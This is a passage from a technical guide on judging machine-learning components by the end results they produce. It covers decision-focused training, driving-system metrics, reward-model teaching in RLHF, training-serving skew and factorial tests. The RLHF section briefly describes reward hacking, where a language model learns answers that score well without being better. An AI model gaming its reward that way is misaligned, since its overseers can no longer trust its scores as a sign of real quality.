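A predictor can also be trained on the quality of the decisions it leads to. In the usual approach, called "predict, then optimize", a model predicts unknown quantities, such as travel times, and an optimiser uses them to pick the best decision. Suppose road A takes 30 minutes and road B takes 32. A model that predicts 40 and 42 is wrong by 10 minutes on each road but still leads to the faster one, while a model that predicts 32 and 31 is nearly correct but sends the driver down the road that takes two minutes longer. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) defines a decision loss, which measures how much worse the chosen decision is than the best one, given the true values. Training on this loss directly is difficult because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged and occasionally switches it. Elmachtoub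 and Grigas therefore derive a smoother substitute, which led to better decisions in route and investment problems, especially when the model was too simple to fit the data well. *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2020) gives a way to train decision trees on the decision loss itself. Both methods require the team to know the optimiser's objective and constraints, and a model trained for one set of decisions may be a poor choice for another.

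### Scoring detection errors by the planned route

A self-driving car usually has a detector that finds nearby objects, a predictor that forecasts their movements and a planner that chooses where to drive. The standard metric for detectors is average precision, which treats a missed car parked far away the same as a missed car braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, instead measure how much the detector's errors change the plan. They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories. Given the objects around the car, it outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy over the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $\hat o$, then add up the differences over the future moments $\Delta$:

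$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat o)\big),\qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position, and perfect detection gives a score of 0. To simplify, suppose that given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. If the detector reports a car that isn't there and the two probabilities swap, the difference is 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car and the probability of driving on falls to 88%, the difference is 0.002.

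Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from recorded scenes. The nuScenes Detection Score, a standard benchmark metric, stayed about the same whichever vehicles they removed, while PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. They also showed people pairs of faulty detections that the two metrics ranked differently and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the one that PKL rated worse. Some participants' comments suggested that they hadn't fully understood the task, and the study didn't test whether detectors with better PKL scores lead to better driving.

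In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues put 16 detectors into the same driving system and tested each on 36 simulated routes. The table shows the absolute correlation of each offline metric with a driving score and with the number of collisions.

| Offline metric | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
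| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned route | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the route's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The planner-centric metrics did worse than the ordinary ones. They measured how far the plan changed in metres and didn't include PKL, so the result doesn't show whether PKL works. A distance in metres also can't distinguish a harmless detour from a dangerous one of the same length. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 is about 0.62 to 0.95, so the ranking of the metrics is uncertain, but average precision was a good guide for choosing among these detectors. Computing the offline metrics took about four minutes, whereas driving the routes took three days per detector.

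When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight, average precision predicted collisions even better (0.96) but the driving score less well. They explain that this weighting favours cautious systems that complete less of the route. A team therefore has to decide how much slow progress matters before choosing a detection metric.

Planner-centric scores also depend on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that they are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Two later papers avoid running a planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a simpler geometric test that penalises a detector when its box leaves part of an obstacle's near side uncovered,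 and checks the metric against collisions in simulation.

How much a better detector improves driving depends on the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses three detectors and two planners to test R2R, a method for adapting published driving models to real vehicles. With one planner, all three improved detectors led to more successful drives, mainly through fewer collisions, but with the other only two did. When given the true objects, the first planner succeeded in 89.7% of cases and the second in 56.8%, so the second would still have failed in about 43% of cases with a perfect detector.

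### Prediction accuracy and simulated driving

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the car drives in a simulator, and each action affects what happens next. Researchers have known for years that the two tests' results can conflict. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reports that two models with identical prediction errors could drive very differently. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), larger errors in forecasting other vehicles' movements were even associated with better driving, a result the paper describes as unrealistic.

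*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when prediction accuracy matters. It combined several predictors with two planners and tested them in 50 simulated scenes where the car had to interact with others. The simple planner uses only the most likely forecast, while the contingency planner prepares for several. The error in the table is the average distance between the best of a predictor's six forecasts and what happened, and the driving score runs from 0 to 1.

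| Predictor | Error | Simple planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True future movements | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple rules of motion | 2.23–3.89 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Forecasting rules such as "everyone keeps going at the same speed" did as well as the best neural network with the simple planner, but did worst with the contingency planner. Better forecasts therefore helped only the contingency planner, which could make use of them. Among the neural networks, forecasts that were a few centimetres more accurate didn't reliably improve driving.

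Autobot's forecasts changed most from one moment to the next, which probably made the simple planner keep changing its route. Standard benchmarks can't detect this because they require only one forecast per scene.

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, consistently leads to better driving. The evidence for this is weak, because the smaller model had collisions in fewer scenes than MTR with the contingency planner (one against four) but in more with the simple planner (eight against six). The results better support the claim that a smaller model can be good enough.

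*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from the self-driving company Waymo, found a much closer relationship between prediction error and driving performance than earlier studies had. The researchers trained models of one design with increasing amounts of computing power, and errors on recordings and failures in simulation fell together. They point out that the earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training goal, any of which could affect driving independently of accuracy. But they count making much more or much less progress than the human driver as a failure, so the simulation also partly rewards imitation. A team can reasonably trust prediction error more when comparing versions of the same model than when comparing different designs.

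The best metric may also depend on the scene. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested 9,059 real-world scenarios and found only a weak relationship between average prediction error and driving performance. They argue that a planner mainly needs an accurate forecast on a motorway, but at a busy junction it needs forecasts that cover everything a nearby driver might plausibly do. Their metric estimates how critical each scene is and gives more weight to the variety of forecasts in critical scenes. They report that it tracks driving performance more closely than error alone does. A predictor could increase variety by adding implausible forecasts, so the metric must also give some weight to accuracy.

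The same problem affects complete driving models, where closeness to a human driver's path can be a poor guide to driving performance. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from drives that ended in a collision were typically 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed drives. A training method that moved the plans by only centimetres raised one model's closed-loop score by 16.5 points and another's by 9.5, even though the second model's plans moved slightly further from the human path.

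Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for complete planners. For seven of them, the rank correlation between distance from the human path and the closed-loop score was close to zero (−0.14 when calculated from the paper's figures, though the paper reports −0.36). PDMS, a newer open-loop score, checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road, near misses, comfort and progress. It predicted the closed-loop score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners (95% interval roughly 0.55 to 0.98).

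The main exception was the planner SafeDrive. It had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe distance in time from other vehicles, but came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since the simulator penalises slow driving. The measure of progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, against 0.45 for the measure of collisions. Collisions still matter, but all eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on avoiding them, which left little difference to measure.

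No open-loop metric can fully replace driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a recording keeps the car in situations a human driver reached, whereas a car driving itself must deal with the results of its own mistakes. Open-loop scores can also penalise safe alternatives to what the human did, and recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. The survey recommends at least one test on real recordings and one simulation in which other road users react.

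### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer people prefer, and train the reward model to score that one higher. Then they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual component metric for a reward model is accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher.

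Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a language model gives answer X with probability $p$ and answer Y otherwise, and their scores are $r_X$ and $r_Y$. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of choosing X, the average score changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\theta}=p(1-p)(r_X-r_Y)$$

With $p=0.5$, scores of 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y give a rate of 0.2, and scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.005. Both reward models rank X above Y, so both have perfect accuracy, but the second moves the language model towards X at only a fortieth of the rate.

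Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, generalise this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers that the language model is likely to give. In the example it is 0.16 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

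$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The result applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the reward model's scores. In a simplified setting, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be a slower teacher than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

Multiplying all the scores by 40 would solve the problem in the example, and developers commonly put different reward models on the same scale. But a reward model can separate good answers from terrible ones that the language model never writes, while giving nearly equal scores to the answers the language model does write. Reward variance therefore depends on the language model too, and the best reward model for one language model may be a bad choice for another.

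To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the scores of a separate high-quality reward model as the "true" reward, in place of people's actual preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order. The table shows three of the first five, the sixth and the true reward.

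| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on own answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on the dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward with differences shrunk | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

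The sixth model had perfect accuracy but improved the answers more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

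These correlations come from only six reward models. Among the five that Razin and colleagues trained, variance and accuracy on the language model's own answers rose together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. The evidence for a separate effect of variance comes mainly from the artificial sixth model and the true reward. Teams choosing among ordinary reward models have a clearer reason to be careful about test data, because the model trained only on the dataset was the best of the five on the dataset's answers and the worst on the language model's own.

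High variance in a reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model either. In another experiment, training against the reward model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Training for too long can also cause reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write answers that score well without being better.

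### When benchmark accuracy helps

Accuracy matters more when a system uses the reward model only to choose an answer. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates $N$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The size of the differences between scores doesn't affect the choice, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

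Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for both uses in *RewardBench 2*. In their benchmark, the reward model usually must pick the one good answer out of four, and most of the prompts are new. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of answers chosen from 16 candidates. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks before this training. The table shows four of the 17. The two scores on the right come from different sets of tasks, so they can be compared only within a column.

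| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama, a different starting model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, less accurate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, with preferences deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best for choosing answers but added almost nothing when used to train the language model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models worked much worse when they and the language model came from different starting models or were trained on different prompts. This fits Razin and colleagues' argument that a reward model's usefulness depends on the language model, although Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance.

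Among the nine reasonably good reward models without such a mismatch, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Only very low benchmark scores predicted poor results. The older RewardBench had a similar weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse language models after training.

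A team that needs a reward model for best-of-N sampling can therefore choose largely by benchmark score, preferably on tasks like its own. A team that needs one for training should use the benchmark only to reject bad candidates. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to the team's own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. The team can then sample answers from its language model and check the reward model's accuracy and reward variance on them. Short training runs are the best final test, but each of Malik and colleagues' runs took two days on 16 GPUs, against about eight minutes for the benchmark, so most teams will be able to do them only for the last few candidates.

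## Finding out why a component's gain did not reach the outcome

If a component improves on its own metric offline but the A/B test shows no gain in the end-to-end objective, or even a loss, the team should first check the test's confidence interval. An interval from −0.5% to +1.5% is consistent with a useful gain, so there may be nothing to explain yet. If the interval rules out any gain worth having, the cause may lie in the offline measurement, how production runs the model, another component that limits the result, or interactions between components. It makes sense to check these in that order, because the first checks take little effort and the later ones are uninformative if production is running the wrong model.

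Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) explain in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* why guessing the cause works badly. Components often fail without an error message, and the true outcomes that would reveal a failure arrive late or only for some cases. Even after a team finds several faults, repairing one may help much more than repairing another.

### Re-checking the offline gain

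Leakage occurs when the offline data contain information that the model won't have in production. A training example built hours after a user's request may include things the user did afterwards. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) calls this future leakage. The model learns to rely on those events, so its offline score rises but the gain doesn't carry over to production. To check, the team can rebuild the test cases using only records that existed at the time of each request, then retrain and compare both models again. If the gain disappears, leakage was the cause.

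*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious form of leakage in LinkedIn's feed-ranking model, which reads a member's history of posts and reactions in order. Someone who spends more than 15 seconds on the first post of a visit is more likely to do the same on the next ones. During training, the model could see these earlier reactions from the same visit, but in production it has to score the posts before those reactions happen. Hertel and colleagues tried hiding posts from the same visit and shuffling their order. Both stopped the overfitting, and they chose shuffling because hiding the posts slowed training.

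The choice of test cases can also distort the score. LinkedIn keeps only 10% of unclicked posts for training, but Hertel and colleagues evaluate on the full data. They warn that discarding negatives inflates AUC and makes it a worse guide to online results. Discarding negatives at random would leave AUC the same on average, but LinkedIn discards only unclicked posts, and one outcome it predicts is whether a member spends a long time on a post, which can happen without a click.

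For example, suppose members click on 100 posts and read them for a long time, read another 100 for a long time without clicking, and ignore 800. The model scores a post from the first group above an ignored post 95% of the time, and one from the second group 70% of the time. Its AUC for long reading is the average, 0.825. If the team keeps only 10% of the unclicked posts, just 10 of the second group remain, and the same model's AUC becomes

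$$\frac{100\times 0.95+10\times 0.70}{110}\approx 0.927$$

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, recommends weighting each sampled case by 1 divided by its chance of being kept. Each remaining unclicked post then counts ten times, and AUC returns to 0.825.

The offline gain may also be noise. If the old and new models classify the same cases, the net gain is the number of cases the new model fixes minus the number it breaks, and its standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of those two numbers. A model that fixes 60 cases out of 2,000 and breaks 40 gains one percentage point, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 2 points. If the team chose this model as the best of 20 candidates on the same test set, that interval is too optimistic.

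Testing on newer data is a good check for both noise and leakage. If a model is trained on data up to 5 January, Zinkevich advises testing it on data from 6 January onwards. If it performs much worse on the next day's data than on held-out data from the training period, some inputs may be time-sensitive. Zinkevich also suggests running a sample of queries through the entire system with the old and new models and measuring how much the final results differ. If they hardly differ, the change was too small to matter. If they differ a lot and the offline gain holds up on new, complete data, the next thing to check is production.

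### Checking that production runs the model the team tested

Training-serving skew is a difference between the inputs or model used in offline evaluation and those used in production. A team can test for it directly by rescoring production sessions offline and comparing each session's two scores. Zinkevich writes that the same example should get exactly the same score in both places, so a difference probably indicates an engineering error. The comparison needs no labels, so the team doesn't have to wait for users' reactions.

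A check for skew is most informative in two stages. First, the team runs the offline model on the exact inputs recorded in production and compares its scores with the production scores. If they differ, the cause is the serving software or the model version. Then the team rebuilds the inputs with its offline pipeline and compares the scores again. If they differ only at this stage, the inputs are the cause. If they agree both times, the team can exclude skew for those sessions.

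LinkedIn compared scores this way after rewriting its whole ranking system. The old system used shared Java code to prepare inputs for both training and production, and the new one couldn't use it. Hertel and colleagues found numerous bugs in the production software, many of them differences in inputs. Fixing them narrowed the gap between offline and online results. In A/B tests, the new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. They don't report how much of these gains depended on the fixes.

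*How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) describes a more detailed investigation at the delivery company DoorDash, which uses a neural network to rank restaurant advertisements. A new version of the network added more than 40 inputs, mostly about promotions and customers' past activity. DoorDash ran this version in shadow mode, in which it scored real requests without affecting what users saw. Its AUC was about 4% lower than in the offline test, and also lower than that of the model already in use.

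They considered three explanations: the inputs might differ between the offline test and production, customers' behaviour might have changed since the offline test, or the serving system might be unstable. To separate the first two, they rebuilt the new inputs for the shadow test's requests in the same way as in the offline test. All the figures in the table are relative to the production model's AUC in September.

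| Model and test | Requests | Source of the new inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | June | None | +0.77% |
| New model, offline | June | Rebuilt offline | +2.1% |
| New model, shadow mode | September | Production | −1.80% |
| New model, replay | September | Rebuilt offline | +2.05% |

The replay matched the offline result from June, which suggested that the inputs were the problem. If customers' behaviour had changed, the replay would have scored badly too. Song and colleagues provisionally ruled out unstable serving because they saw no obvious outage in the logging service. That evidence is weaker, since the replay would also have scored well if production had loaded the wrong version of the model.

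The table also shows that the offline gain was smaller than it seemed. The production model scored 0.77% higher in June, so the new model's advantage in the same week was about 1.3%, not 2.1%. The replay also used fresher inputs than production could supply, so it doesn't show what the new model could achieve in production.

Song and colleagues found two faults in the inputs. The offline test was set up as if every new input were one day old, but most of the values in production reflected activity from two or three days earlier. The production store also never deleted old entries, so if the latest update had no value for a customer, the old value stayed in place, whereas the value was missing in the offline data. For one input about a customer's history with a particular restaurant, they estimated that 45.6% of the values were left over in this way.

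To confirm the effect of stale inputs, they trained four models on inputs that were one, two, three or four days old. Offline AUC fell as the inputs got older, with the largest drop between one and two days, and the gap between offline and online results shrank. Choosing the delay that best matched production reduced the gap from 4.3% to 0.76%. Part of this reduction came from a lower, more realistic offline score, so it doesn't mean the product improved by the same amount. The release brought the largest business gain of any version of the ads ranker that year, but it also included other improvements.

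The leftover values remained, and removing their effect requires recording the inputs production uses and training on those. Zinkevich recommends this method and reports that YouTube's home page improved significantly after YouTube adopted it. *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which over 99% of inputs matched after the team did this.

Recording every input in full takes a lot of storage when each one includes a long history. *USDB* (2026), a paper about storage at ByteDance, describes saving only the most recent actions and rebuilding the rest later. Timestamps alone aren't enough to rebuild the history correctly, because a record of someone watching a long video may arrive hours late and then appear in the middle of the history. The system also tracks which records were available to the model at the time. According to *USDB*, AUC frequently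 improves offline at ByteDance while A/B results get worse, and mismatched histories are one of the main causes.

Skew can also be part of a system's design. On Instagram Reels, an early ranking stage used stored descriptions of videos in production but calculated fresh ones during training. In *Memory Layer*, Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured a 5% to 12% gap between training and production in normalised entropy, which is log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average rate. The stored descriptions could come from an hours-old model and from older data, and some videos had none, which never happened during training. They made the store part of the model during training, which reduced the gap from 12.11% to 1.64% on one task but only from 5.24% to 3.42% for reshares. Engineers can now also evaluate the model offline with the stored descriptions, so missing or outdated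 ones lower its score before launch.

Comparing scores case by case is better than comparing the overall distribution of each input. Shankar and Parameswaran point out that a model may have thousands of inputs, and that on large datasets a statistical test can flag differences too small to matter. Distributions are more useful for estimating whether a change in users explains a drop. In their example, a model that predicts taxi tips was 80% accurate in one district and 50% accurate in another. If the next 600 rides include 100 from the first district and 500 from the second, its expected accuracy is

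$$\frac{100\times 0.8+500\times 0.5}{600}=55\%$$

If its actual accuracy is 54%, the mix of rides explains nearly all of the difference from earlier results. If it is 40%, something else has changed.

### Replacing a component's output with a corrected one

Once the team has ruled out skew, it should check whether the component still limits the final result. In a substitution test, the team replaces the component's output with a corrected or alternative one, runs the rest of the pipeline, and measures the final result. In a RAG system, for instance, it can give the language model the labelled passages instead of the retrieved ones. If the answers barely improve, a better retriever won't help much until something later in the pipeline changes, such as the language model or a packing step that loses the answer.

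In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues used people to make these corrections in the image-captioning system with the teddy bear and the blender. Its detector passes words to a language model, which passes captions to a reranker. They ran the system on 1,000 pictures and paid online workers to rate the captions. A caption counted as satisfactory if most workers gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.

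In other tasks, workers corrected each component's output. They added and removed objects and activities in the detector's output. For the language model, they marked captions that made no sense or read badly, and the researchers removed these. The workers did this without seeing the picture, because the language model doesn't receive it either. For the reranker, they looked at the picture and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each correction, the researchers ran the remaining components again and had workers rate the new captions.

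| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best component to improve, but correcting the reranker helped more. This comparison somewhat favours the reranker, because people corrected it by choosing the final caption themselves, and other people then judged that caption. A real reranker is unlikely to match the judges' taste so well. Even the corrected reranker couldn't fix every case, because for 19.2% of the pictures most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

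The captions were slightly worse overall with the corrected activities, although the detector's output was more accurate. The 0.7-point drop could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found individual cases that explain how it can happen. When given the right activity, the language model sometimes wrote nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". The same weakness led it to mention a person wearing glasses in the teddy bear's caption.

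They conclude that weaknesses in the language model hold back improvements to the detector. The individual cases support this, but it barely shows in the averages. Making the three corrections separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, 27.5 in total, and making them all together gained 29.1. However, the language model's correction could only remove bad captions, not add good ones, so the experiment didn't test a language model that could make better use of the detector's words.

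The corrections and ratings cost $1,850 in total, about half of it for the language model. That is probably much cheaper than building a better detector and then finding that it doesn't help. The method requires outputs that people can read and correct, so it wouldn't work directly on the vectors that many retrievers and rankers exchange.

A team can interpret its own substitution test similarly. If a perfect output leaves the final result unchanged, the component isn't what currently limits it. If a perfect output makes the result worse, a later component probably depends on the old errors. If a perfect output helps a lot but the new component didn't, the component still matters, and the new version may have improved the wrong cases or added errors that overlap with those of other components. The team can check this by counting how many of the cases with better component output also had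 better final results.

A perfect output shows the most a component could contribute, which may be far more than any real version would. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to simulate a realistic improvement. The choice of corrections matters because a new model usually fixes the easier errors first, while a random sample would include difficult ones too.

### Changing two components together

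A substitution test can miss a component that matters only in combination with another, like the better first step in the two-step arithmetic system. A factorial test finds such cases by running every combination of the old and new versions. Suppose a RAG team tests a new retriever and a new reader, which is the language model that writes the answers, and gets these scores:

| | Old reader | New reader |
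|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 60 | 63 |
| New retriever | 58 | 70 |

Tested alone, the new retriever loses 2 points and the new reader gains 3. If their effects simply added up, the two together would score 60 − 2 + 3 = 61. They actually score 70, and the difference is the interaction:

$$70-58-63+60=+9$$

The new retriever loses 2 points with the old reader but gains 7 with the new one. A team that tested it only in the existing pipeline would have rejected it. An interaction near zero would mean the retriever has about the same effect with either reader, so the reader wouldn't explain the disappointing result. A negative interaction would mean the two improvements partly duplicate or interfere with each other.

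An interaction takes more data to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four scores. If each score is the percentage of correct answers on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 3 to 15 percentage points. With 100 questions per set, it is about −10 to 28, which is too wide to be useful. Asking all four systems the same questions usually narrows the interval.

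Lukassen and colleagues built CAFE to run and analyse larger tests of this kind. In the study of questions from Wikipedia, they combined three retrieval settings, three language models and a final step that could be on or off but returned the answer unchanged either way. This gave 18 configurations and 900 answers. The table shows the average grades out of 2, with the results for the final step on and off combined.

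| Language model | No retrieval | Retriever | Retriever and reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | 1.30 | 1.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.13 | 1.61 | 1.78 |

Retrieval with reranking added 1.23 to the smallest model's grade but only 0.65 to the largest model's, an interaction of −0.58. The passages help the smallest model more because it contains less of the information they provide. Part of the difference could come from the maximum grade of 2, which leaves good systems little room to improve. But the largest model's advantage was also greater without retrieval when the grades were analysed as ordered categories.

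CAFE summarises the importance of each choice with partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}}+SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in grades that the choice accounts for, measured as a sum of squares, and $SS_{\text{residual}}$ is the variation that none of the choices or their interactions explain. The value was 0.228 for retrieval, 0.052 for the language model and 0.019 for the interaction between them. Each value has a different denominator, so they don't have to add up to 1.

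The values also depend heavily on which options were tested. Retrieval comes out far ahead of the language model mainly because one of its three options was no retrieval. The column averages have a variance of about 0.17 and the row averages about 0.03, but without the no-retrieval column both variances are about 0.012. A team that already has a retriever and is deciding whether to add a reranker or switch language models would be wrong to conclude from this study that retrieval matters four times as much. The team also still needs the table of averages, because partial eta squared gives neither the direction of an effect nor its cost.

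CAFE correctly found no significant effect for the final step, which did nothing, even though pairs of otherwise identical configurations differed by up to 0.08. The gap of 0.03 between the two best language models with reranking is therefore too small to act on. When Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the grades at random 500 times, CAFE reported a significant effect 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. CAFE also warned that the significance tests in the main study might be unstable and that the effect sizes were more reliable.

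A team investigating a single disappointing launch should usually start with two components, to limit the number of configurations. One is the component that changed, and the substitution test often suggests the other.

### Tracing faults without labelled answers

Factorial and substitution tests need a way to grade the final result. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) propose a method for systems without labelled answers that uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how an output should respond to a change in the input. For example, if someone adds artificial fog to a photograph, an object detector may miss some objects but shouldn't report new ones.

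The method runs the system on an original input and an altered copy, records every component's output, and checks each component against its rules. A run counts as a failure if any component breaks one. The failure score of component $i$ and its share of the blame are then

$$FC_i=\frac{\text{failed runs in which component } i \text{ broke a rule}}{\text{all failed runs}},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

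Chowdhury and D'Souza tested this on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects and passes some of them to specialised classifiers. With fog, the detector's score was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the classifier that reads speed signs and 0.10 for the one that reads main signals. By the formula, the scores should add up to 1, but these add up to 0.85, and those for one kind of image noise add up to only 0.25, so the order of the scores is probably more informative than their size.

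The order can mislead too. If the detector misses a speed sign in the fog, the speed-sign classifier doesn't run on the altered picture, and the published procedure counts this against the classifier as well. The detector also has more rules to satisfy, including a requirement that each box overlap the original by more than 90%. Chowdhury and D'Souza state that the scores correlate with failure but don't establish its cause.

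A component can also be consistent but wrong, since giving the same wrong answer to both pictures breaks no rule. Conversely, a harmless change in its output can count as a failure even if the final result stays right. In a simpler test with three image classifiers, the method estimated each one's accuracy to within 2 percentage points, but it picked a custom network as the weakest when VGG16 was slightly less accurate (79.84% against 80.00%).

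After a disappointing launch, it would be most useful to compare the old and new components on the same altered inputs. If the new one breaks its rules more often, it may be less stable in production than expected from its offline score. The team can then correct that component's output by hand in a small sample of the failed cases and see whether the final result improves. This needs far fewer labels than grading the whole system from the start.

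## Evaluating the whole system and deciding what to launch

Once a team has found and fixed whatever kept a component's gain from reaching users, it still has to decide whether to launch. That decision requires measuring the whole system, and more realistic measurements take more resources. *Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, a textbook chapter, recommends combining several levels of evaluation. In practice, a team starts by running tests that need few resources on many candidates, then runs the more resource-intensive tests on only the best few.

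| Method | How it works | Typical time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of complete tasks | Both versions do the same stored tasks, and a grader scores the final results | Minutes to hours | Real users, and anything outside the set |
| Replay of logged traffic | The team estimates users' responses from choices the old system made at random | Hours | Options the old system never showed |
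| Interleaving | Each user sees one list merged from both versions | Days | Speed, and the effect of a list as a whole |
| A/B test | Separate random groups use each version | Weeks | Slow reactions, and effects that cross between groups |
| Long-running holdout | A small random group stays on the old version | Months | Small effects |

### A fixed set of complete tasks

The simplest way to test the whole system is to run it on a golden set, a set of inputs that each have a known correct result or a rule for checking the result. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 cases that cover each main use and each known kind of failure. The team stores them alongside its prompts and runs them after every change.

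Commey's experiment suggests that even harmless-looking prompt edits are worth testing. It compared five versions of a prompt on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were extracting data in a strict format, answering from retrieved passages with citations, and following instructions. Prompts that specified the required output more firmly improved extraction for both models. But when Commey appended generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of Qwen's retrieval answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

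A fixed procedure generated the 30 cases from a smaller handwritten set, so they carry less information than 30 independent ones. A drop of 17 is still unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop from 26 to 23 could easily be. Even with 200 separate cases for each version and a success rate near 80%, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 8 points. A golden set of this size is therefore useful for detecting severe failures, but too small to show whether a new retriever gained one point.

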